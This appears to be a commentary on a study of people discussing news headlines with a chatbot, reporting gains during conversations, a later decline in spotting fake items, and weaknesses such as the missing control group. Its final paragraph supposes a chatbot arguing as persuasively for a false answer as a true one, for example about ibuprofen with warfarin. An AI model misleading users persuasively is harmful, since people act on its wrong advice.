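Discussing items with the chatbot raised people's accuracy on those items by about 21 percentage points on average. People who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right almost always kept theirs. But their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly mistook for real ones.

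The paper's title calls this a failure to build lasting skills. The data support that claim, but they give weaker support to the stronger claim that AI weakens people's judgement. People's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that drop was not statistically reliable. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom after a long conversation could explain part of the decline. Because the researchers left out items that people had seen before, the results don't show whether people still had the right answers about the discussed headlines weeks later, which matters most for a correction.

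The chatbot in this study was also unusually reliable, because Rani and colleagues first tried it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. In ordinary use, nobody removes the cases it gets wrong, and it may argue just as persuasively for a false answer as for a true one. A user who asks it to check its earlier advice about ibuprofen is relying on the system that made the mistake. The chatbot should therefore link to something the user can check without it, such as the leaflet that comes with the warfarin.
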